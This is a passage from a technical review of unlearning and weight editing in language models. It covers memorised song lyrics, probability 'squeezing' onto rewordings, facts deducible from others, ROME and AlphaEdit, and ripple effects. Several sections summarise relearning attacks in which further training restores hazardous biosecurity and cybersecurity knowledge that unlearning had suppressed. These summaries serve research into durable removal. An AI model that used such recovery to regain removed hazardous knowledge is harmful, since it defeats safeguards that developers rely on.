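All of this assumes the developer knows which text to remove. Jha and colleagues searched a sample of training data for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found pieces of it in at least 147 documents, including a Python file and a sandwich review. Lyrics can also appear in documents older than the song. About a fifth of one song by The Weeknd matched text from before its release, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

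They then tried to suppress 50 songs and books in each of six models. They divided each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters, and counted a window as extractable if the model assigned its second half a probability of at least 0.001 given the first half. When the forget set consisted of these same windows, SimNPO reduced the number of extractable windows by 99.4% on average, but it also reduced the number by 86.3% in the songs and books that were meant to be kept. With forget sets found by searching the training data, SimNPO reduced the number much less and was no more selective.

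So the models stopped reciting almost everything, perhaps partly because the retain set contained only Wikipedia text. Peleg and colleagues greatly reduced such damage by using retain examples that closely resembled the forget set. Here, those examples would have been other lyrics and novels.

Unlearning reduced the models' knowledge of what the works say less than their ability to recite them. Accuracy on questions about content fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, from a starting level of 22–35%. Most of that drop came from Qwen3-8B, which lost 21.9 points. With UNDIAL, a gentler algorithm that trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with the target tokens made less likely, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points across three models, and the target windows were still eliminated. These scores combine questions about the suppressed works with questions about the others, so they don't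 directly measure how much a model still knew about a song it could no longer recite.

A model can still recite a passage after being retrained from scratch without any exact copies of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token sequences that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the sequence. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

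## What survives when only some statements of a fact are deleted

Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of passages from the training data and retrained their model, but it could still complete deleted passages, partly because near-duplicates and fragments remained in the data. Deleting a fact raises a similar problem. A deletion request usually covers one statement, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", but the model may be able to express the fact in other words or state other facts that imply it.

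### Where the probability goes

When an algorithm lowers the probability of one answer, other answers must become more probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Kemou Li and colleagues report that much of the lost probability goes to close variants of the deleted answer. They call this the squeezing effect.

A simplified calculation shows why it happens. Suppose a model gives each possible answer $v$ a score $z_v$ and a probability $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. One step of gradient ascent against the answer $y$ changes the scores by

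$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

Each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the answer in the forget set, 0.3 to a rewording of it and 0.1 to a wrong answer. A step with $\eta = 2$ changes these to about 0.29, 0.58 and 0.13. The answer in the forget set loses about half its probability, but the model still gives the right information 87% of the time, compared with 90% before.

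Kemou Li and colleagues found real cases like this when they used NPO to remove a tenth of TOFU from Llama-3.2-1B. One question asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now answered, "She mainly writes in English." This counted as a successful removal under scores based on matching the original text.

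To test whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. Another language model then judged how close each answer was in meaning to the deleted one. The most probable answers were the closest in meaning. Answers after NPO were nearly as close, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the facts. Both NPO and gradient ascent at first raised the probability of these variants. Gradient ascent eventually lowered it, but by then the model was answering questions by repeating the word "always".

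Their remedy is to make the model forget its own most likely answers too. The simpler version applies a share $\lambda$ of the unlearning pressure to the model's most probable tokens at each position. The score of an alternative token $v$ then changes by $\eta(p_v - \lambda q_v)$ instead of $\eta p_v$, where $q_v is the part of that share assigned to $v$, so the score rises less or falls. The other version samples whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and adds them to the forget set.

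The whole-answer version scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability when removing 5% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for retraining. When removing 10%, it scored 0.64, barely above NPO's 0.63. On the WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge, both methods reduced another model's accuracy almost to chance, but its general knowledge score fell from 58% to 54% with the remedy and to 44% with NPO.

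The squeezing effect occurs even when a model has learned a fact from only one wording. TOFU gives each fact in a single question-and-answer pair, so the model must have drawn on pretraining to produce the rewordings. Varied restatements could still strengthen the effect by giving the rewordings more probability to begin with. They might also counteract it by leading the wordings to share features, so that ascent on one would weaken the others. Kemou Li and colleagues did not vary the training text, so their results can't show which influence is larger.

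### Deletion text in one form or in many

Wu and colleagues found that using three deletion wordings instead of one helped on the Perry facts but made little difference on TOFU+. They scored the models right after unlearning, so their results don't show whether the facts would stay forgotten. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by training unlearned models further on harmless text.

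The experiment used a Llama-2-7B model that had learned all of TOFU and then unlearned what it knew about ten authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. After unlearning, the model was trained on one of two sets of questions and answers. One set asked other things about the same ten authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

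After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the missing names, but a few updates on the second set restored them. This is surprising because questions in the first set could contain the missing names, such as one about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Similar sentence structure therefore mattered more than a shared subject.

In an earlier benchmark, on-topic text restored more unlearned knowledge than other text did, but the benchmark used more training steps for some sets of text than for others. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

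The likely explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the answers' opening words, which were nearly the same in every answer (for example, "The full name of the author is"). Gradient ascent raised the loss on these shared words more than on the names. Later training on other authors' names made the shared words probable again, which also brought back the missing names.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the test questions in many different forms and used the rewrites for unlearning. This time, the loss rose about equally on the names and the surrounding words. After 50 steps of unlearning, the further training that had previously restored the names restored none of them. The varied text also did less damage. The average score on the authors to be kept was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with uniform text. On real authors, it was 0.49 compared with 0.40,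 and on general facts it was 0.61 in both cases. Part of this advantage arose because the varied text removed the names in fewer steps.

The test may somewhat favour the varied text, because the later training used the original question form and the researchers had selected rewritten questions that differed from the originals. The average similarity between the deletion questions and the later training questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical strings. Further training on questions closer in form to the rewritten ones would be a harder test.

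Changing only the deletion text prevented this failure, so it happened largely because that text was uniform. But the models had also learned the names from uniform questions, and the experiment didn't test whether learning them from varied restatements would also have prevented the failure.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if an algorithm removes every wording of a fact, someone may be able to work the fact out from what the model still knows. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules for deducing facts from one another, and $U$ the facts that an algorithm removes. Wu, Yadav and colleagues call a fact $k$ deeply unlearned if

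$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R),$$

where $\Omega$ gives everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules. This is close to the standard that kernel contraction sets for a belief base, but with a fixed list of rules in place of full logic.

For example, suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child ($k$). The model also knows that

- Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross ($a$),
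- Camila's husband is Xavier Ross ($b$), and
- Wyatt's mother is Camila Flores ($m$).

$m$ implies $k$ by itself. Together, $a$ and $b$ also imply $k$, by the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child (the rule ignores stepchildren). If nothing else in the model can be used to deduce $k$, the two smallest sets whose removal achieves deep unlearning are $\{k, m, a\}$ and $\{k, m, b\}$.

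Wu, Yadav and colleagues score an algorithm by recall, the share of such a set that it removes, using whichever set gives the highest share. They also measure accuracy, the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. An algorithm that removes only $k$ and $m$ has a recall of 2/3, even though anyone can still deduce $k$ from $a$ and $b$. If the model knew ten facts and lost $k$, $m$, $a$ and two unrelated ones, recall would be 1 and accuracy 5/7, or about 0.71.

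Researchers tried to remove 55 family relationships one at a time from four models, using gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and WHP. No method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept for any model. The best result was for gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall reached 0.8. Removing only the target fact was easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of other facts.

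The damage was mostly to similar facts. With gradient ascent on the two larger models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for birth years, birthplaces and jobs but was only 0.6 for family relationships. The task was difficult because the researchers gave the algorithms the target fact but not the facts that supported it. When the algorithms removed supporting facts, they did so through the same spreading damage that harmed unrelated knowledge.

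However a model learned the target fact, the fact may still be deducible from others, because rewording the target doesn't change what the other facts imply. Fixed deduction rules also miss weaker evidence. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* describes a model that no longer states who runs a company but still identifies who signs its executive decisions. The study used a language model to judge what someone could infer from such facts, and found that even facts to which the unlearned model assigned low confidence could undermine removal.

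### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

Two methods from 2026 add supporting facts to the forget set before unlearning. Wang and colleagues look for chains of facts that lead from the subject of the target fact to its object. They repeatedly ask the model about the people and things named in its answers, and search its activations for others that the answers leave out. A second model then checks whether each chain supports the target fact.

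Their method chooses which facts to remove by finding a minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the model has these confidences:

| Chain | Fact about Ron | Fact about Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is the father of both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Molly is the mother of both | 0.80 | 0.85 |

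These numbers are invented. The minimum cut removes the facts that Arthur is Ginny's father and that Molly is Ron's mother, for a total of $0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70$. The other two facts stay in the retain set because neither is enough without the removed fact it was paired with.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts, chosen because each had many supporting chains. They compared removing only the targets, the targets plus every supporting fact they found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. In the table, "chains broken" is a score that reaches 1 when at least one fact in every chain is gone from the model. "Neighbours kept" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer did not change.

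| Model and method | Facts removed | Chains broken | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, NPO with a retain term | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 |
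| | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Gemma4-31B, NPO with a retain term | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The best trade-off was for NPO on Qwen, where the minimum cut broke most of the remaining chains and reduced neighbouring knowledge by 6 percentage points. On Gemma, many chains survived the minimum cut. The perfect scores for removing all supporting facts from Gemma mean little, because a model that can no longer answer any question about the subject has also lost every chain. The minimum cut worked less well with more targets, and the average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the chains for the added targets.

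Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, select training examples to unlearn, rather than facts. In one case they describe, a training example states a company's plan to buy another for $850 million. Deleting that example may not be enough if another gives the same figure for the company's largest investment of the year.

They link training examples in a graph. The strength of a link depends on the people, relations and values that two examples share, how similar they are in meaning, and whether they push the model's activations in similar directions. A score then spreads outward from the examples named in the request:

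$$r \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,P^{\top} r + \rho\, s.$$

Here $s$ puts all the weight on the named examples, $P$ spreads the score along the links in proportion to their strength, and $\rho$ is the share that returns to the named examples at each step. The unlearning algorithm is then applied at full strength to the named examples and at reduced strength to the highest-scoring neighbours.

Khan and colleagues compared this with running the same algorithm on the named examples alone. Leakage is the share of test prompts, including paraphrases and indirect questions, that still drew an answer very close to the deleted one. PISTOL is a dataset of interconnected invented facts. These results are for deleting whole answers:

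| Model and dataset | Leakage, named examples only | Leakage, with neighbours | Perplexity on kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | 93% | 47% | 2.61 → 3.27 |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | 56% | 7% | 1.09 → 1.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | 94% | 13% | 1.05 → 1.96 |

The last column shows how perplexity changed when the neighbours were included. Khan and colleagues accept any perplexity up to 10, but this is a loose limit. For Llama, the rise from 1.05 to 1.96 means the typical probability of a correct token in a kept answer fell from 0.95 to 0.51. The method also reduced leakage much less when it had to delete one detail and keep the rest of the answer, from 94% to 87% for Llama and from 100% to 82% for GPT-2 Medium on TOFU.

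A graph like this should make varied restatements of a fact easy to find, since they share people, relations and meaning. But it would also link them to other facts about the same person, and the results on partial deletion suggest that it is still hard to separate a fact from its context.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model may fail every test of a fact and still contain it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. The unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ must carry no information about the answer $Y$, or $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

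Nobody can directly compute whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights, so Deeb and Roger test for relearning. They choose facts that give no information about one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on some and test it on the others. A correct answer must therefore come from information still in the weights. AGM's Recovery postulate would require deleted facts to return like this.

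One study used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to unlearn facts that Llama 3 8B had acquired in pretraining, including the dates of historical events. After retraining, accuracy on the test facts was at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same retraining. With RMU, retraining restored most of the accuracy on dates even when unlearning had been strong enough to ruin much of the model's other knowledge. The methods had therefore mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

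Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the newest comparable study, which used the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. They found that activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share, and that unlearning mainly changes activations along those directions. Further training often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along other directions. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning loss.

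The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about computer security, where guessing would score 25%. "MLP Breaking" pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes shared directions from each weight update.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
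| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The model regained about 91% of its original advantage over guessing after RMU, but only 20% after the best combination. Much of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU did little without it. The ranking also depends on the test. MLP Breaking with CIR alone looked best immediately after unlearning, but the combination's effect lasted better.

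Further training can still undo common unlearning methods. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model's accuracy on biosecurity questions was 26% after NPO and rose to 51% after further training. By contrast, Peleg and colleagues report that facts removed with JensUn++ did not return when they trained the model further on the retain set or went on to unlearn other topics. This was a milder test than Deeb and Roger's, because the later training used none of the facts the model was supposed to forget.

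Researchers may be able to predict which facts will return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measures how accessible a fact remains inside an unlearned model. Models with more accessible facts recovered more of them and needed less training (a correlation of −0.70). The relation between accessibility and recovery held within each of eight unlearning methods, but it weakened to +0.33 after adjusting for how well the models seemed to forget and how much other ability they kept.

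The same study cites earlier evidence that finetuning-based unlearning disables a retrieval pathway shared by many facts but leaves the facts themselves in place. This would explain why retraining on some facts restores others. It also complicates the prediction that a fact is easier to remove when several wordings share one route. An algorithm could block that route for every wording at once, but later training on other facts could reopen it for all of them.

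### Whether the original training affects recovery

Deeb and Roger also tested facts that the model learned in finetuning, which paired random names with random birth years. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these facts was below 35%, compared with at least 88% for pretrained facts. After RMU, the recovery rate for the finetuned facts was still high.

The true difference may be even larger than these figures show. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, mostly by guessing. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate just above 30% is about what complete removal of the facts would produce.

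The test can also detect hidden facts learned in finetuning. Deeb and Roger built a model that stored birth years in its earlier layers, then ran unlearning only on the later layers. Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell to 35%, but retraining on some of those facts raised accuracy on the others to 83%. So the low recovery rates in the main experiment are probably not due to the test missing such facts.

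So relearning, unlike deduction from other facts, seems to depend on how the model learned the target. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, which fits Chew and colleagues' finding that models forget finetuned knowledge faster. But as in that study, repetition or variety could also explain the difference, because Deeb and Roger used only one set of finetuned facts and did not vary its wording or the number of exposures.

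## Overwriting a fact by editing the weights

Deeb and Roger's tests showed that common unlearning methods mostly hid pretrained facts without removing them. Model editing might do better, because it replaces the old answer with a new one. By the Levi identity, an edit that makes a model say Reid Perry's father is Xavier Ross should also remove the belief that his father is Richard Perry. But researchers usually judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer, which doesn't show whether the old fact was removed.

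### A layer as a key–value store

The dominant approach, locate-then-edit, first finds the parts of a network that matter most for recalling facts. The earlier experiments behind it, which Suresh and Hariharan (2026) summarize in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that recall depends heavily on a few feed-forward modules in the middle layers.

A feed-forward module contains two weight matrices. The first helps turn a token's activations into a list of numbers $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into the module's output, $v = Wk$. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) treats $W$ as a store of facts in which each key $k$ retrieves a value $v$. At the last token of "Reid Perry", the key represents him and possibly the relation in question, and the value carries information about the answer.

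ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from 2022, changes one fact in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The father of Reid Perry is" and record the key $k_1$ at the end of the name.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for a value $v_1$ that makes the model answer "Xavier Ross".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_1$ retrieves $v_1$.

In the simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan give, the last step adds this matrix to $W$:

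$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta$ by $k_1$ gives exactly $v_1$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

$$\Delta k = (v_1 - Wk_1)\,\frac{k_1\cdot k}{k_1\cdot k_1}.$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. It is 1 for the edited prompt and 0 for a key perpendicular to the edited one. A similar overlap determined how far the damage from gradient ascent spread in the linear model described earlier.

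### One edit, five prompts

The overlaps in this table are invented, but they show how an edit can change too little and too much at once.

| Prompt | Overlap with the edited key | Likely answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The father of Reid Perry is | 1 | Xavier Ross |
| The dad of Reid Perry is | 0.9 | Xavier Ross |
| Reid Perry has a father named | 0.4 | Richard Perry |
| The birthplace of Reid Perry is | 0.6 | Possibly a wrong place |
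| The child of Richard Perry is | 0.05 | Reid Perry |

Suppose all three wordings about Reid's father originally retrieved the same value. The edit moves each output toward the new value by the share in the second column. If the later layers respond to whichever value is closer, the model gives the new answer only when the overlap is above 0.5, so it still gives the old answer to the third prompt. The edit also applies more than half of the shift to the question about Reid's birthplace, though the shift has nothing to do with birthplaces. The last prompt has a different subject, so its key barely overlaps with the edited one, and the model still names Reid as Richard's child. Given that Richard is a man, this answer still implies the old belief, so the edit has not achieved contraction.

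Word order affects the overlap because a language model processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Reid Perry" can reflect only the text up to that point. "The father of Reid Perry is" and "Reid Perry has a father named" therefore produce different keys at his name, even though both are prompts for the same fact. "Reid Perry has a birthplace called" produces the same key there as the second prompt, because the two differ only after the name.

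*User as Engram* (2026) reports a small test on a model with a different memory architecture. After the researchers wrote each of four facts into the model under one phrasing, it answered 10 of 20 rewordings correctly. The successful rewordings tended to end in the same words as the original phrasing. When the researchers wrote each fact under all five of its rewordings, the model answered all 20 correctly, but it was then being tested only on phrasings that had already been written into it.

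*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models edited with longer passages often failed to recall a fact from the passage unless the prompt included the text that had preceded it, especially if the fact came late in the passage. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the same difficulty with attributes that always came late in a biography.

### Restricting the edit

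MEMIT, the successor to ROME, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit modifies this method to protect other facts. Fang and colleagues estimate the keys of facts to preserve from 100,000 facts selected at random from Wikipedia, and collect these keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then look for directions in which the protected keys have almost no extent. These are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues below 0.01. If $\hat U$ contains these eigenvectors as columns, then

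$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top$$

is a projection that keeps the part of a key lying along those directions and deletes the rest. Since $PK_0 \approx 0$, any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the protected facts almost untouched:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0.$$

The full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $K_1$ contains the keys of the facts to edit, $V_1$ their new values, and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the difference between the new values and the current ones. $K_p$ contains the keys from previous edits, which the update is also meant to preserve, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the update from growing too large.

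For a single edit with no earlier ones, this simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top P}{1 + k_1^\top Pk_1}.$$

Unlike in ROME, the edit acts only through the part of $k_1$ that the protected keys don't use. But two facts with the same key still change together, whatever the projection. The projection also preserves facts in the protected sample that should change as a consequence of the edit. For example, if someone edits the team that Lionel Messi plays for and the protected sample includes the country he lives in, the method would keep the country fixed even if joining the new team meant moving abroad.

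After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model favoured the new answer over the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 94.2% of rewordings (64.4% and 61.4% with ROME). Its score on similar facts about other subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so those facts were only partly protected. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced these scores but found that performance deteriorated after about 5,000 edits.

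The high scores for rewordings don't show that the old fact is gone. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains that the usual test counts an edit as successful if the new answer has a lower loss than the old one. A model could pass while still giving the old answer almost as much probability as the new one.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a benchmark of several thousand edits and tested each with questions about related facts. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. To test the editing methods fairly, they counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself and questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table shows ROME's accuracy on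 GPT-2, averaged over three groups of facts.

| What should hold after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prince is Nicholas's sibling | 26.5% |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 37.9% |
| The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Nicholas as a sibling | 37.7% |
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

The examples illustrate the four kinds of question, and the percentages cover all questions of each kind. Models were much more accurate when a question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", scoring at least 86.8% in every setting.

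Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. On randomly chosen facts, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% after editing with ROME. The model could therefore work out many of the new fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but it did so less often after its weights were edited.

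When an edit failed to spread correctly, the old answer often disappeared anyway. In samples of 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME, the models gave the original answer in only 20.5–27% of cases. In the rest, they declined to answer or produced something else that was wrong. Much of the failure was damage to related knowledge rather than resistance to the edit.

AlphaEdit has similar problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited single facts in GPT-J and checked related ones. AlphaEdit correctly updated 67% of the facts that should have changed but disrupted 71% of those that should have stayed the same. The averages for five editing methods were 63% and 65%. Damage was more common when the keys of the facts to be kept were close to the edited key, as the formula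 predicts. They measured this in existing facts and did not vary how close the keys were, so other differences between the facts could contribute.

Huang, Liu and colleagues' own method plans the new values of related facts together and rejects edits that look likely to fail. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72% for logical consequences, compared with 61% for AlphaEdit, when both had a list of related facts to edit. The researchers acknowledge that holding back more related facts would better test whether the changes spread by themselves.

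### Whether an edit is a rational change of belief

These tests assume that we know which facts should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unclear. They list twelve problems with defining a good edit, constructing tests, and assuming that language models have beliefs to edit.

If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the new fact doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Philosophers have tried to answer such questions by asking which possible world is most similar to the actual one, but they don't agree on how to measure similarity. AGM leaves the same choice to its selection function.

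A rational agent's conclusions should also depend on its other beliefs. If an agent learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should revise its estimate of whether the species is venomous, but the size of the revision depends on what it already believes about animals. Hase and colleagues know of no editing study that checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions. An edit also usually states a claim, such as that the Space Needle is in London, without a source or evidence that would help an agent decide how much to trust it.

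A more basic objection is that a language model may have no single set of beliefs. It learns from text by many people who disagree, so it may imitate different speakers in different contexts, and an edit might change only one of these imitations. Hase and colleagues think later training for truthfulness may give a model beliefs of its own, but nobody knows to what extent. Even if it does, a few training steps on "The Space Needle is in London" need not trigger any process for revising beliefs. Pretraining rewards predicting fixed text and never requires a model to update its other knowledge after learning that something has changed.

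To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of text about people and things from Wikidata, a public database, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it. Some properties depended on others. For example, a person's place of education affected the probabilities of different occupations. They then fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities from observed frequencies, to the same text. If $o_u$ is a possible place of education for person $s$ and $o_d$ is an occupation, the Bayesian model uses

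$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\,p(o_u \mid s).$$

An edit counts as new evidence about $o_u$, and the formula gives the resulting probability of each occupation.

One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new place of education but did not change her occupation.

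This result was typical. The edits used a form of LoRA that makes a rank-one change to the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. In cases where a dependent fact should have changed, the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt 100% of the time. Its answers about the dependent fact matched the Bayesian model's 97% of the time before the edit and 1% afterwards. Facts about other people hardly changed.

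The 1% figure depends partly on the choice of ideal reasoner. In the Bayesian model, a person's occupation depends on the person only through place of education, so sentences that directly state Grace's occupation get no special weight. A reader who had seen many such sentences might reasonably still believe that she was a producer. Hase and colleagues accept that other Bayesian models are possible, and that a larger language model might do better. Their language model also assigned inconsistent probabilities to statements and their negations before any edit, so editing can't have caused all of its incoherence.

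The language model behaved like a belief base that lists Grace's education and her occupation as separate sentences, so replacing one leaves the other in place. Training on text that directly states a fact's consequences may therefore make the model's beliefs about those consequences less sensitive to later edits of the fact.

### Consequences that a model stores separately

Iofinova and Alistarh (*Behemoth*, January 2026) found further evidence of this in models with 31 million parameters. They trained the models only on artificial facts, each consisting of a subject, a relationship and an object, with no natural language. The simplest data set had 120,000 subjects with six facts each, and they trained the model on each fact 460 times. They then changed individual facts with ROME, LoRA or ordinary finetuning of all the weights.

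In one experiment, two relationships always had matching values, so either fact determined the other. ROME changed the target fact every time, but the matching fact changed in only 90% of cases. Even a perfect correlation in the training data had not made the model store the two facts as one.

Another experiment used chains of facts like these:

- Mary works at Acme.
- Acme is in Springfield.
- Mary lives in Springfield.

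The training data stated all three facts, although the third follows from the other two in this world. After an edit to where Mary worked, the fact about where she lived changed almost 0% of the time, whichever method the researchers used. The model had apparently memorized the third fact separately. It could accurately learn facts about only 80,000 subjects, a third fewer than with the simple data. Deriving the extra facts would have taken very little more storage. Training for five times as long on 120,000 subjects did not fix this.

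How freely the weights could change also affected how much the edit disturbed related facts. Iofinova and Alistarh tried to make the model forget a whole relationship by giving every subject the same value for it. When they finetuned all the weights, the matching relationship survived almost intact. The model forgot much more of it with a low-rank update, which can change the weights in only a few independent directions. Full finetuning can alter the target alone, but a low-rank update may be too limited to do so without altering what related facts share.

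These models are tiny and their sentences follow a rigid pattern, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary language models. The study shows that a consequence can survive an edit because the training text stated it directly. Iofinova and Alistarh did not vary how many sentence forms each fact had, so the study doesn't show what happens when the text states one fact in several wordings.

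### Which facts resist editing

*LMEnt* describes tests of editing facts through the prompt, using prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". An edit succeeded if the model answered "Rome". Edits succeeded most often when the subject and the original answer had rarely appeared together in training (in 1 to 10 training steps, compared with 100 or more). At the first checkpoint, edits succeeded 58–78% of the time, but after about one pass through the data, facts whose subject and answer had often appeared together became hard to change. Edits also worked better on facts that the model had alternated between getting right and wrong during training.

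*Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) uses the term "stubborn knowledge" for facts that survive such prompts, either because the model is too confident of the old answer or not confident enough of the new one. In one case, the model was only slightly less confident of the new answer, "English", than of the old one, "French".

Results for weight editing are different. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning, and found that edits were less effective when the model had given the new fact a low probability before the edit. Early tests found no significant correlation between an edit's effectiveness and the probability of the old fact. Similarly, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) observed that the edits lost during later finetuning tended to involve rare new answers. The old answer did not always return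 when an edit was lost. After finetuning erased the edited answer "Philadelphia", one model answered "London" instead of its original answer, "Paris".

The ROME formula suggests why the strength of the old fact might matter less when editing weights than when putting a new statement in the prompt. A statement in the prompt has to compete with the stored fact, but the update $v_1 - Wk_1$ subtracts the value that $k_1$ currently retrieves, however often training reinforced it, so a well-established fact is as easy to overwrite on the edited prompt as any other. Resistance would have to come from other keys, other layers or other facts that imply the old one.

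Results from Cohen and colleagues' benchmark fit this explanation. They made 1,000 edits to facts about popular subjects and 1,000 to facts about subjects of all levels of popularity. Averaged over four models, about 77% of the edits about popular subjects and 75% of the others succeeded well enough to be evaluated. But when they used ROME to edit GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 5.5% for the popular subjects and 53.8% for the others. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. More of those dependent facts probably also appear directly in the training data, as in the example of Mary's home.

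This comparison is only suggestive, because the models knew fewer facts about the less popular subjects, and some of those edits may have added a fact without replacing one. The comparison also does not separate the effect of wording from that of frequency.

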